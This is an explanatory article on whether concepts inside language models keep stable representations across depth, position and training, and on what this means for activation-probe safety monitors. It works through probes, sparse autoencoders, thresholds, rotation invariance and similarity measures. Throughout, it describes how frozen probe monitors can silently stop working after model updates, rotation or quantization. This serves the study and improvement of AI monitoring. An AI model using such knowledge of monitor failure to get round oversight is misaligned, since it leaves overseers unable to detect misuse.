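# Do internal representations keep a stable meaning across depth, position and training?

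## Background: how concepts are read from a model's activations

A large language model converts text into vectors (lists of numbers) and transforms them step by step to predict the next word. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Simple tools can recover many properties of a text from its activations, such as its language, its topic, or whether it asks for something dangerous. AI companies have begun to use such tools as safety monitors.

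Engineers typically train a monitor of this kind on activations from one layer of one version of a model, then leave it running while users feed the model longer texts and the company updates it. The monitor keeps producing scores even if they no longer track the concept. If they don't, the model may now encode the concept differently or not at all. The monitor may also have tracked something else from the start, such as the vocabulary of dangerous requests rather than the danger itself.

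### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps one vector for each token's position in the sequence, usually with several thousand entries. Each vector starts as an embedding that the model looks up in a table, so the token "bank" starts from the same table entry in "river bank" and "bank loan".

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Write hₗ for the vector at one position when it reaches layer l, and uₗ for that layer's output. Then

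hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + uₗ

and, going back to the beginning,

hₗ = h₀ + u₀ + u₁ + … + uₗ₋₁.

This running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, splits each layer's output into two parts. An attention module carries information between positions, which is how the vector at "bank" comes to reflect the word "river" before it. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately, then transforms that information. Models also rescale the vectors along the way, a step the survey omits from its equations for simplicity.

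Each layer only adds to the vector, so an early layer's contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, though it can become a small part of the total. The vector also has the same number of entries at every depth, so a researcher can apply a classifier built for layer 10 at layer 20, but the result may not mean anything.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) calls this the readout matrix. Each token's score is the dot product of its row with the final vector, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With a final vector of (2, 1) and a row of (3, −1), the score is 6 − 1 = 5. Another function then turns all the scores into probabilities for the next token. The unembedding matrix connects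 the final vector directly to words, but the model has no built-in equivalent for its middle layers. Tools called lenses are designed to supply one.

### Concepts as directions

A single entry of a residual-stream vector rarely means anything by itself. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out the individual axes, so rotating the coordinate system and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the computation unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors that may combine thousands of entries.

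The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction v. The dot product v·h should then measure how strongly the concept is present in the activation h, and adding v to h should push the model's behaviour towards the concept. The superposition hypothesis is that models encode many more features than their vectors have entries. A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Features with nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other's readings. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1, a feature present at strength 10 along one adds 1 to the reading along the other.

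The linear representation hypothesis has a weak version, in which some concepts have a direction of their own, and a strong version, in which all concepts do. Barez and colleagues count the success of linear classifiers and of interventions along single directions as support for the weak version. They cite features that lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces as evidence against the strong one. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings, which seems right.

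The usual way to find a direction is to train a linear probe. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, give the baseline recipe: start from a labelled dataset, and fit a logistic regression to the activations of one layer. The result is a vector w and a number b, and for each new activation

score = w·h + b.

Suppose w = (0.5, −1, 2), b = −1 and h = (2, 1, 1.5). The score is 1 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 2. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this into a probability of about 0.88 that the property is present. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

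The difference of means is a cruder method that needs no fitting. It subtracts the average activation of the texts that lack the property from the average activation of the texts that have it. If the averages are (1, 1) and (4, 1), the direction is (3, 0). Logistic regression also accounts for how the examples scatter around their averages, and it will tilt w away from a noisy direction if that separates the two groups better. The two methods can therefore return different vectors from the same data at the same layer. A comparison of directions from two layers or two model versions has to use the same method for both, or part of the apparent change will come from the method.

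A high probe score shows that a linear classifier can recover the property from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test this by steering. During generation they replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change, and check whether the output changes as the concept would predict. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. They also caution that, although researchers have found a direction that steers models towards or away from refusing requests, other structures in the same model may also encode refusal.

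### Sparse autoencoders

Training a probe requires choosing a concept in advance and having labelled examples of it. Without labels, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the activation has entries, and rebuilds each activation from a handful of them. The dictionary's units are called latents.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes how active each latent is:

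z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),

where σ is a function that sets many of the values to zero, commonly by cutting off everything negative. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its activity and adds up the results:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over a large body of text:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but Barez and colleagues point out that the slope of a count is zero almost everywhere, so it would provide no training signal. They also explain that designers usually fix each direction dᵢ at length 1 because the SAE could otherwise shrink every z and lengthen every direction to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

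Take an activation with four entries, h = (3.1, 10, 1.8, 8), and a dictionary of eight latents. Suppose the encoder sets five of them to zero and leaves three active:

| Latent | Activity | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "cooking" | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
| 2, "French text" | 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| 3, "a request" | 10 | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 6, 0, 8) |

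The contributions add up to (3, 10, 2, 8). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. With λ = 0.01, the penalty on activity is 0.01 × 17 = 0.17, so the loss is 0.05 + 0.17 = 0.22. A researcher now has a short description, roughly "a request about cooking, in French", instead of four numbers with no evident meaning.

After an SAE is trained, a person or another language model labels each latent by looking at the texts on which it is active. These labels, including the ones in the table, can be wrong. An ordinary SAE is trained on activations from one place in one model, while crosscoders, a later variant, share their latents across several layers or models.

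### From a score to an alarm

A monitor needs a rule for when to act on a score. Suppose a probe gives four harmful prompts scores of 9, 7, 5 and 1, and six harmless prompts scores of 6, 2, 0, −1, −3 and −4.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs here. The harmful prompts scoring 9 and 7 each rank above all six harmless prompts, the one scoring 5 ranks above five, and the one scoring 1 ranks above four. The harmful prompt ranks higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

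The threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. At a threshold of 4, the probe catches three of the four harmful prompts, a detection rate of 75%, and raises one false alarm among the six harmless ones, a false-positive rate of about 17%. Raising the threshold to 6.5 moves the same probe to a different operating point, with no false alarms but a detection rate of 50%.

Subtracting 4 from all ten scores doesn't change their ranking, so the AUROC is still 0.875. But if the threshold stays at 4, the monitor now catches only one in four harmful prompts. A probe's AUROC can therefore stay the same while the monitor built on it mostly stops working, and this failure will not show up in studies that report only AUROC.

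Real systems also have to turn the scores of many tokens into one decision, and they need far lower false-positive rates than the example's. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read activations from a single layer in the middle of the model. The simplest averages its score over all the tokens of a prompt. Another keeps a moving average, in which each new token counts for half, and uses the highest value that average reaches. The threshold is chosen on a separate validation set to minimise a weighted sum of false positives and misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes probes that use one layer or join the vectors of several layers end to end. Their scores are averaged over a sliding window during training so that one outlying token cannot cause a whole conversation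 to be flagged. The complete system, which combines probes with a separate classifier, flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a trial on production traffic.

### Why companies use activation monitors

Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra compute. A text monitor runs a second language model over the conversation, whereas a probe reuses vectors that the first model has already computed. A probe can also work while the model is still writing its answer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that score every token in the same pass that generates it, so a system can intervene partway through a response.

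Estimates of how much computation probes save depend on what they are compared with. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors with roughly a millionth of the computation. Kramár and colleagues estimated that their probes used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model classifier. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), found that probes matched a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

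Several leading developers now use the method. Kramár and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has deployed misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system adds about 1% to the computation required. Anthropic's Fable model uses the same two stages to guard against cyber misuse, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. OpenAI serves two of its models, Sol and Terra, with activation classifiers that can intervene, according to its *GPT-5.6*. It also monitors its own internal use of models, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of that system, ahead of a model-based reviewer.

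Outside the large companies, *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs probes on live traffic. Users specify the layer, token positions and probe in a configuration file. These settings stay the same until someone edits the file, even if the model changes.

### What changes when a model changes

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. In pretraining, developers start with random weights and adjust them over trillions of tokens so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. They save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Almost all of the model's representations form during pretraining.

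Fine-tuning continues training from a finished checkpoint with much less data and a narrower aim, such as following instructions, refusing harmful requests or writing better code. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, usually by a small amount. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead freezes an original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The low rank restricts the form of the correction, but its effect can still be large.

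Quantization is meant to save memory and time, not to teach the model anything. It stores the weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The rounding errors slightly alter the activations, and each layer passes its errors on to the next.

None of these operations changes the probe's w, b or threshold. As long as the new version of the model keeps the same vector length, the probe will still return a score for each new activation, without the error message that a change in vector length would produce.

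## What "the same meaning" can mean

Whether a probe still detects the same concept after an update depends on what "the same" requires. Researchers use at least four tests:

- Same direction: fit a probe by the same method before and after the change, and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 (1/√4,096) in size, so even 0.3 is far from chance.
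- Same firing pattern: run the same texts through both versions, and check whether the two directions are active on the same texts and to the same degree.
- Same information: train a new probe on the new activations, and check whether it does as well as the old probe did on the old ones.
- Same effect on later computation: steer both versions with the direction, or remove it from their activations, and compare what happens to the output.

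The tests work equally well for comparing two layers, two positions in a text or two checkpoints. The third test uses a refitted probe, which is trained from scratch after the change, but most deployed monitors depend on a frozen probe, which is not retrained.

### Four kinds of change

In a two-dimensional example, harmful prompts have activations (1, 0) and benign ones (−1, 0). The probe has weights w = (1, 0) and bias b = 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score is above 0. Harmful prompts score 1 and benign ones −1, a separation of 2.

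Suppose an update rotates the activations by an angle θ. Harmful prompts move to (cos θ, sin θ) and benign ones to the opposite point, so the frozen probe's scores become cos θ and −cos θ. At 60 degrees the gap between the two scores has halved from 2 to 1. Without scatter the ranking would still be perfect, but real activations vary around these points. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, the original probe catches 97.7% of harmful prompts before the rotation, with 2.3% false alarms and an AUROC of 0.998. After a 60-degree rotation it catches 84%, with 16% false alarms and an AUROC of 0.92. At 90 degrees the gap is zero and the frozen probe does no better than chance. Beyond that it tends to rank benign prompts above harmful ones. A probe refitted after the rotation does as well at every angle as the original did before it.

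Translation adds the same vector to every activation. Adding (−2, 0) puts harmful prompts at (−1, 0) and benign ones at (−3, 0). Harmful prompts still score higher than benign ones, but every score is now below the threshold, so the monitor flags nothing. Adding (2, 0) would make it flag everything, and adding (0, 5) would not affect it. A new threshold is enough to correct these errors.

"Erasure" here means only that a linear probe can no longer recover the property where the monitor reads. It brings the two groups together, for instance at (0, 0), so a refitted probe fails too. Even so, the information may still be in the model. In one synthetic test, Lee and Kondor hid two values, each +1 or −1, in 64-dimensional vectors and trained probes to detect whether the two were equal. Linear probes were right 50.1% of the time, about chance, while probes that could also multiply entries together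 were always right. A property can also disappear from one layer and survive at another.

In reassignment, the old axis starts to track a different property. Suppose the model now uses the first entry for language, with French at 1 and English at −1, and the second entry for harm. The frozen probe then scores every French prompt 1 and every English prompt −1, whether or not they are harmful. This is harder to notice than a 90-degree rotation, which moves all the scores towards zero. If half the earlier prompts were harmful and half the current ones are French, the overall distribution of scores is unchanged. A careless test could even give an AUROC of 1 if all its harmful examples were in French and all its harmless ones in English.

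The first three tests judge these changes differently:

| Change | Direction of a refitted probe | What the old direction responds to | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90° | different | neither group | succeeds |
| Translation | same | harm, with all scores shifted | succeeds |
| Erasure | none to compare | neither group | fails |
| Reassignment | different | another property | succeeds if harm has a new direction |

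The fourth test requires more than the activations at one layer, because the effect also depends on the weights that come after. Suppose an update leaves all the activations at that layer unchanged but sets the next layer's weight on the first entry to zero. The direction, the firing pattern and the information stay the same, and the frozen probe works as well as before. But the model no longer uses what the probe detects, and may have stopped refusing prompts that the monitor still flags.

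### Why direction alone cannot settle meaning

A model can also pass every test except the one on direction. Every layer has matrices that read from the residual stream and matrices that write to it. Let Q be a rotation matrix. (Mirror images work too; the general term is an orthogonal matrix.) Such a matrix satisfies QᵀQ = I, which means that it preserves all lengths and angles, and that Qᵀ undoes it. Now change the model's weights as follows:

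- replace each embedding e with Qe;
- replace each writing matrix W with QW;
- replace each reading matrix W, including the unembedding matrix, with WQᵀ.

Every residual-stream vector h then becomes Qh. A reading matrix computes WQᵀQh = Wh, so each layer receives the same input as before and computes the same update u, which it writes as Qu. The sum is Qh + Qu = Q(h + u), so the next layer starts from the original sum rotated by Q. The unembedding matrix undoes the rotation, and every token gets the same score as before. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this as a theorem and call it computational invariance.

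The theorem has a condition on how the model rescales its vectors between layers. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by a measure of its length. Rotation doesn't change length, so the model can rotate and divide in either order. But RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by a learned number, called a gain, and gains are tied to individual axes. For example, h = (3, 4) has length 5. Dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8), and gains of 2 and 1 turn this into (1.2, 0.8), so a layer with reading vector (1, 2) reads 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees turns h into (−4, 3) and the reading vector into (−2, 1). The same gains now produce (−1.6, 0.6), and the layer reads 3.8. Multiplying the gains into the reading vector before rotating fixes this. The reading vector becomes (2, 2), which rotates to (−2, 2), and the layer reads 2.8 with or without the rotation.

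An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a rotation is compatible with this step only if it leaves that direction unchanged or exactly reverses it. Ashkboos and colleagues remove this restriction by moving the subtraction into the writing matrices, so that any rotation works.

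The rotated model gives the same answer to every prompt, and the rotated probe Qw gives the same score as before, since (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. The frozen probe computes w·(Qh), which may bear no relation to the original score. A change of direction is therefore not enough to show that a concept's meaning has changed, and because directions can be reassigned, an unchanged direction is not enough to show that the meaning has stayed the same.

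Engineers do rotate models in practice. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the invariance to prepare models for 4-bit storage. If a company compressed its model this way without updating the probes on its residual stream, the model would behave almost the same, but the probes would very probably be useless for monitoring it. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the old weights and includes no such rotation step, so experiments are needed to find out how far it turns a concept's direction. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that if the distribution of starting weights has no preferred direction, gradient descent is just as likely to produce a rotated version of a network as the original. There is therefore no reason to expect two models trained separately from such random weights to share a direction for any concept.

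Lee and Kondor prove that if two models give identical scores to all tokens on all inputs, an invertible linear map connects their final-layer vectors, plus a constant shift if the readout includes one. The proof assumes that the vectors and the readout matrices use all the available dimensions. Such a map can stretch and shear as well as rotate, so a probe moved from one model to the other must first apply the inverse of the map to keep its scores. The result covers only the final layer, and Lee and Kondor expect looser relationships in earlier layers. Identical behaviour guarantees less about the middle layers, which many monitors read.

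### One rotation for the whole network

A change of direction between layer 10 and layer 20 cannot be dismissed in the same way as an arbitrary choice of coordinates, because the layers share a residual stream. The skip connection copies hₗ forward to the next layer without multiplying it by a matrix. If layer l used the rotation Qₗ and the next layer used Qₗ₊₁, the copied vector would arrive as Qₗhₗ instead of the correct Qₗ₊₁hₗ. Fixing this would take an extra matrix, Qₗ₊₁Qₗᵀ, on the skip connection, which a standard transformer does not have. *ARO* (2026) describes the symmetry as coupling all the matrices that touch the residual stream.

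Ashkboos and colleagues ran into this limit while trying to shrink models by rotating the activations and deleting the least important axes. They found that the signals at different blocks were "not aligned", so they had to give each block its own rotation and add the missing matrices, which added some computation. This suggests that the layout of the residual stream changes considerably with depth. It isn't direct evidence about any particular concept, because their rotations followed the directions in which the activations vary most.

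When a concept's direction changes with depth, training must have produced the change. Suppose harmful prompts sit at (1, 0) in layer 10 and at (0, 1) in layer 20. The layers in between must have added (−1, 1) to harmful prompts and (1, −1) to benign ones, replacing the old direction with a new one. This uses some of the model's capacity, so it is reasonable to look for a function that the change serves. The same reasoning doesn't apply to differences between two separately trained models, because their coordinates can differ for no reason.

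### What similarity scores leave out

Comparing probes one concept at a time is slow, and researchers often use a single score for whole sets of activations instead. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues popularised. It starts by running the same texts through two models, or two layers, and storing the activations in matrices X and Y with one row per text. After subtracting the average from each column, it computes the dot product between every pair of texts within X, and does the same within Y. CKA is the cosine between these two tables of dot products, treated as long lists of numbers. An equivalent formula is

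CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Rotation doesn't change CKA, because it leaves dot products unchanged. Subtracting the averages removes the effect of translation, and the division removes the effect of uniform scaling. In the two-dimensional example, a 90-degree rotation gives a CKA of exactly 1, although the frozen probe's accuracy is at chance.

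Kornblith and colleagues intended this because they wanted to compare networks trained from different random weights. The coordinates of such networks are arbitrary, so a score that depended on them would have been useless. Their score still changes under some invertible linear maps, because a score unchanged by all of them could not distinguish between any two sets of activations with at least as many independent dimensions as texts.

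Procrustes analysis has a similar blind spot. It centres both sets of activations, usually rescales them, finds the rotation that lays one set as closely as possible over the other, and measures the remaining misfit:

distance = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖.

The rotation it finds can also serve to repair a frozen probe, but the distance measures only the misfit left after that repair.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that linear CKA measures how well linear probes fitted to X and Y agree. For each set of random target values for the texts, one takes the best linear decoder from X and the best from Y, with a penalty on large weights, and compares their outputs. Linear CKA is the average agreement over many such targets, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A high CKA therefore means that probes refitted to each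 representation give similar outputs on average. The paper also proves that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar decoder outputs on average, though the reverse need not hold.

An average over random targets can also fail to show whether a probe still works for the one concept that a monitor needs, so that probe still has to be run. Suppose the first coordinate encodes topic and the second encodes harm, with four prompts at (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). If an update erases harm by setting the second coordinate to zero, no probe can detect harm, yet CKA between the old and new representations is 0.99995. If the update erases topic instead, CKA drops to 0.01, although a frozen probe for harm still works perfectly.

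*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) argues that CKA understates what post-training does to a model. Across 23 pairs of base models and their instruction-tuned versions, the average change was 12.9% by CKA and 25.1% by Shesha, Raju's own measure. For Llama models, the figures were 6.5% and 34.0%. The gap more likely comes from how much weight each measure gives to small directions, as in the example with topic and harm, than from Shesha's sensitivity to rotation, which Raju emphasises. The formula given for this comparison correlates the two models' tables of cosine distances between prompts, and rotating all of a model's activations together leaves those distances unchanged. The two measures' percentages are also on different scales, so 25.1% is not literally twice as much change as 12.9%.

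Similarity scores do no better on the effect test. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and gave some of them an extra objective that pushed individual neurons to specialise in one digit. Both kinds were right about 98.5% of the time. CKA was 0.976 for both, and their Procrustes scores did not differ significantly. But the specialised networks used more separate pathways for different digits, and correctly classified 28.2% of heavily blurred images, compared with 31.8% for the ordinary networks. The differences are modest and the networks tiny, so the study shows that the scores can miss such differences, but not how much they miss in a language model.

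### Representational drift in the brain

Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier and called it representational drift, in which the code changes while the function it serves stays roughly the same. *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex* (Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues, 2017) tracked neurons in mice for a month while the animals ran through a virtual T-shaped maze, where a visual cue showed them which way to turn. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the recordings. Of the neurons with a strong preference for one part of the maze, 60% changed their preference within two weeks and 80% within 30 days, though the mice's behaviour was stable. A linear decoder, the equivalent of a probe, located a mouse to within 47 cm on average when tested on the day it was fitted, compared with about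 1.5 m by chance. Its error grew with the time between fitting and testing. Refitted decoders kept working, and changing their weights by about 12–25% per session was enough to compensate for the drift. The rate of drift may also depend on the property represented. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* found that, in another brain region, decoders from the first day stayed accurate for longer on the animal's surroundings than on its choice of turn. The analogy with language models is limited because a mouse's code drifts while the animal repeats a task, whereas a deployed model's weights stay fixed until someone changes them.

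### Changing the definition instead of the model

Rotation, translation, erasure and reassignment all happen inside the model. A probe's meaning can also change while the model stays the same, because a person decides which of the probe's training examples count as positive. One could conclude that labels such as "truth" come entirely from the observer and not from the model.

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) collected activations from sixteen open models for statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Some statements were true and some were false. Others were about invented entities ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates") or came from fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. They also added random vectors that matched the overall statistics of real activations.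 They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then relabelled one of the other groups as true and retrained the probe on the same activations.

They counted how often the two probes disagreed about the statements that were true under both definitions:

| Domain | Invented entities relabelled | Fiction relabelled | Random vectors relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.8% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
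| Medical treatments | 12.2% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Word definitions | 40.6% | 8.2% | 7.3% |

When statements about invented words were counted as true, the probe's direction often turned by nearly 90 degrees, and 32.7% of the genuinely true word definitions went from accepted to rejected. The model's activations were the same in both cases, but someone who saw only the two probes might have concluded that its representation of truth had drifted.

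Dies and colleagues interpret the flips as a weakness in how models represent truth, especially for unfamiliar content. That may be part of the cause, but the new labels also change the distinction the probe is trained to make, and a linear boundary has to move to include a new group. Relabelling random vectors, which have no content, caused more flips than relabelling fiction in two of the three domains, so some of the movement comes from training a probe on different labels.

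The results for fiction support the idea that the observer chooses what the label means, since a probe can count fiction as true or as not true with little effect on its other classifications. The idea holds less well for invented entities, whose activations lie much closer to those of true statements. Including them disrupts how the probe classifies ordinary facts. What else changes when an observer chooses a definition therefore depends on the model's geometry.

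A comparison between two layers or two checkpoints has to keep the concept's definition and the probe's training examples fixed. This can be difficult when a text redefines a word, as in a game of "opposite day", because the activations may change too. It can also be difficult for "harmful", because whether the term includes violent fiction or security research depends on a company's policy. Two teams that define it differently could train probes that disagree even about prompts both teams would label the same way.

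## Feature splitting: whether there are fixed units to compare

A researcher can hold a probe's definition of a concept fixed, but a sparse autoencoder learns its latents without predefined concepts. Many studies of stability nevertheless match the dictionary from one layer or checkpoint with the dictionary from another and count how many latents persisted, vanished or appeared. Such a count measures a change in the model only if two dictionaries trained on the same activations would contain the same latents, and often they don't.

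### Why larger dictionaries split latents

Feature splitting happens when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an early case involving base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, and a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

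Extra latents allow finer distinctions, which reduce the reconstruction error. But splitting can also lower the sparsity penalty without adding information. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe all nine combinations, with two latents active at a time. A dictionary of nine latents can have one for each combination, so only one is active at a time.

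Suppose blue is the direction (1, 0) and square is (0, 1), so a blue square has the activation (1, 1). The six-latent dictionary rebuilds this activation using two latents, each with an activity of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The larger dictionary has a "blue square" latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71), which rebuilds the activation alone with an activity of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. It therefore has a lower loss but no latent for "blue", even though the network's representation of colour has not changed.

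Many recent SAEs use TopK, which keeps the k largest latent activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. TopK needs no sparsity penalty, but training still favors combined latents, because each one frees one of the k places for another latent.

Splitting may be a by-product of this kind of tool. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares transcoders with VPD. Transcoders are relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, while VPD divides a model's weights into components. The number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary, which the paper attributes to splitting. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 components regardless of how many were available, but this steadier count doesn't show that its components are the model's own units.

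### Splitting and absorption in first-letter latents

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied the first letter of a token, a property whose correct value is known for every token. They used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and trained logistic-regression probes on the same activations for comparison. In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, two latents align with the "starts with L" probe. Latent 7112 is active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on those starting with a capital "L".

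To detect such splits, they used k-sparse probing, which picks the k most useful latents and trains a probe on those alone. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of its positives that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 60% of L-tokens were lowercase, and one latent detected those perfectly while another detected the rest, the first latent alone would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, for an F1 of 0.75. Adding the second would raise F1 to 1. The measured increases were smaller, typically 0.05 to 0.1, and Chanin and colleagues counted a split whenever one more latent raised F1 by over 0.03. For the letter N, a second latent barely raised F1. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs. This kind of splitting does little harm, since anyone who finds both latents can use them together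 to detect the whole concept.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In a dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not activate on the token "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activates instead. Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much along the probe direction.

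Chanin and colleagues then asked the model to name the first letter of "short" and set individual latents to zero. Zeroing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the right answer far more than zeroing any other latent. Once they had removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The activations therefore still contained the first-letter information, and the model used it, even though the latent that a researcher would have labelled "starts with S" did not activate.

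The incentive is the same as for the blue square. If "starts with S" is (1, 0) and the rest of "short" is (0, 1), one latent in the direction (0.71, 0.71) can replace two active latents, because "short" never occurs without its first letter. In a toy model with four features, an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others".

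Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of positives that the probe classifies correctly. A token counts as absorbed if the probe detects the letter, no first-letter latent fires, and another latent aligned with the probe has by far the largest effect on the answer. The rate rose with width and sparsity, and they found absorption in every SAE they tested. The measure probably understates the problem, because it ignores cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point attention has moved the letter information to another position.

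*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that these rates are measured against supervised probes, not the model's own units. It accepts the intervention on "short" as support for absorption in one latent of one dictionary. It also describes an opposite fault, hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents merges correlated features into one.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add a training penalty for latents with similar directions being active together, and report less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction. No latent in the Gemma Scope dictionaries matched the logistic-regression probes at detecting first letters, so a monitor that relied on a single latent could miss particular words that a simple probe would catch.

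### Small dictionaries miss things, and large ones combine them

If larger dictionaries only split the latents of smaller ones, researchers could treat the two as describing the same features at different levels of detail. Leask and colleagues tested this using SAE stitching. They added a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. A drop meant that the latent carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while a rise meant that it duplicated information already there.

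Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted latents by their cosine with the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary. On GPT-2, a small, early language model, they called latents below 0.7 "novel". Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 were novel relative to a dictionary of 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine with the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary is only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's mean squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's error rises half as much, so the smaller dictionary was missing some information and not just describing it coarsely.

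The other latents could replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary. Some closely resembled several of these at once, as in the blue-square example.

To test whether the latents of a large SAE have parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's latents instead of on the model's activations. It described 49,152 latents with 2,304 "meta-latents", about four per latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

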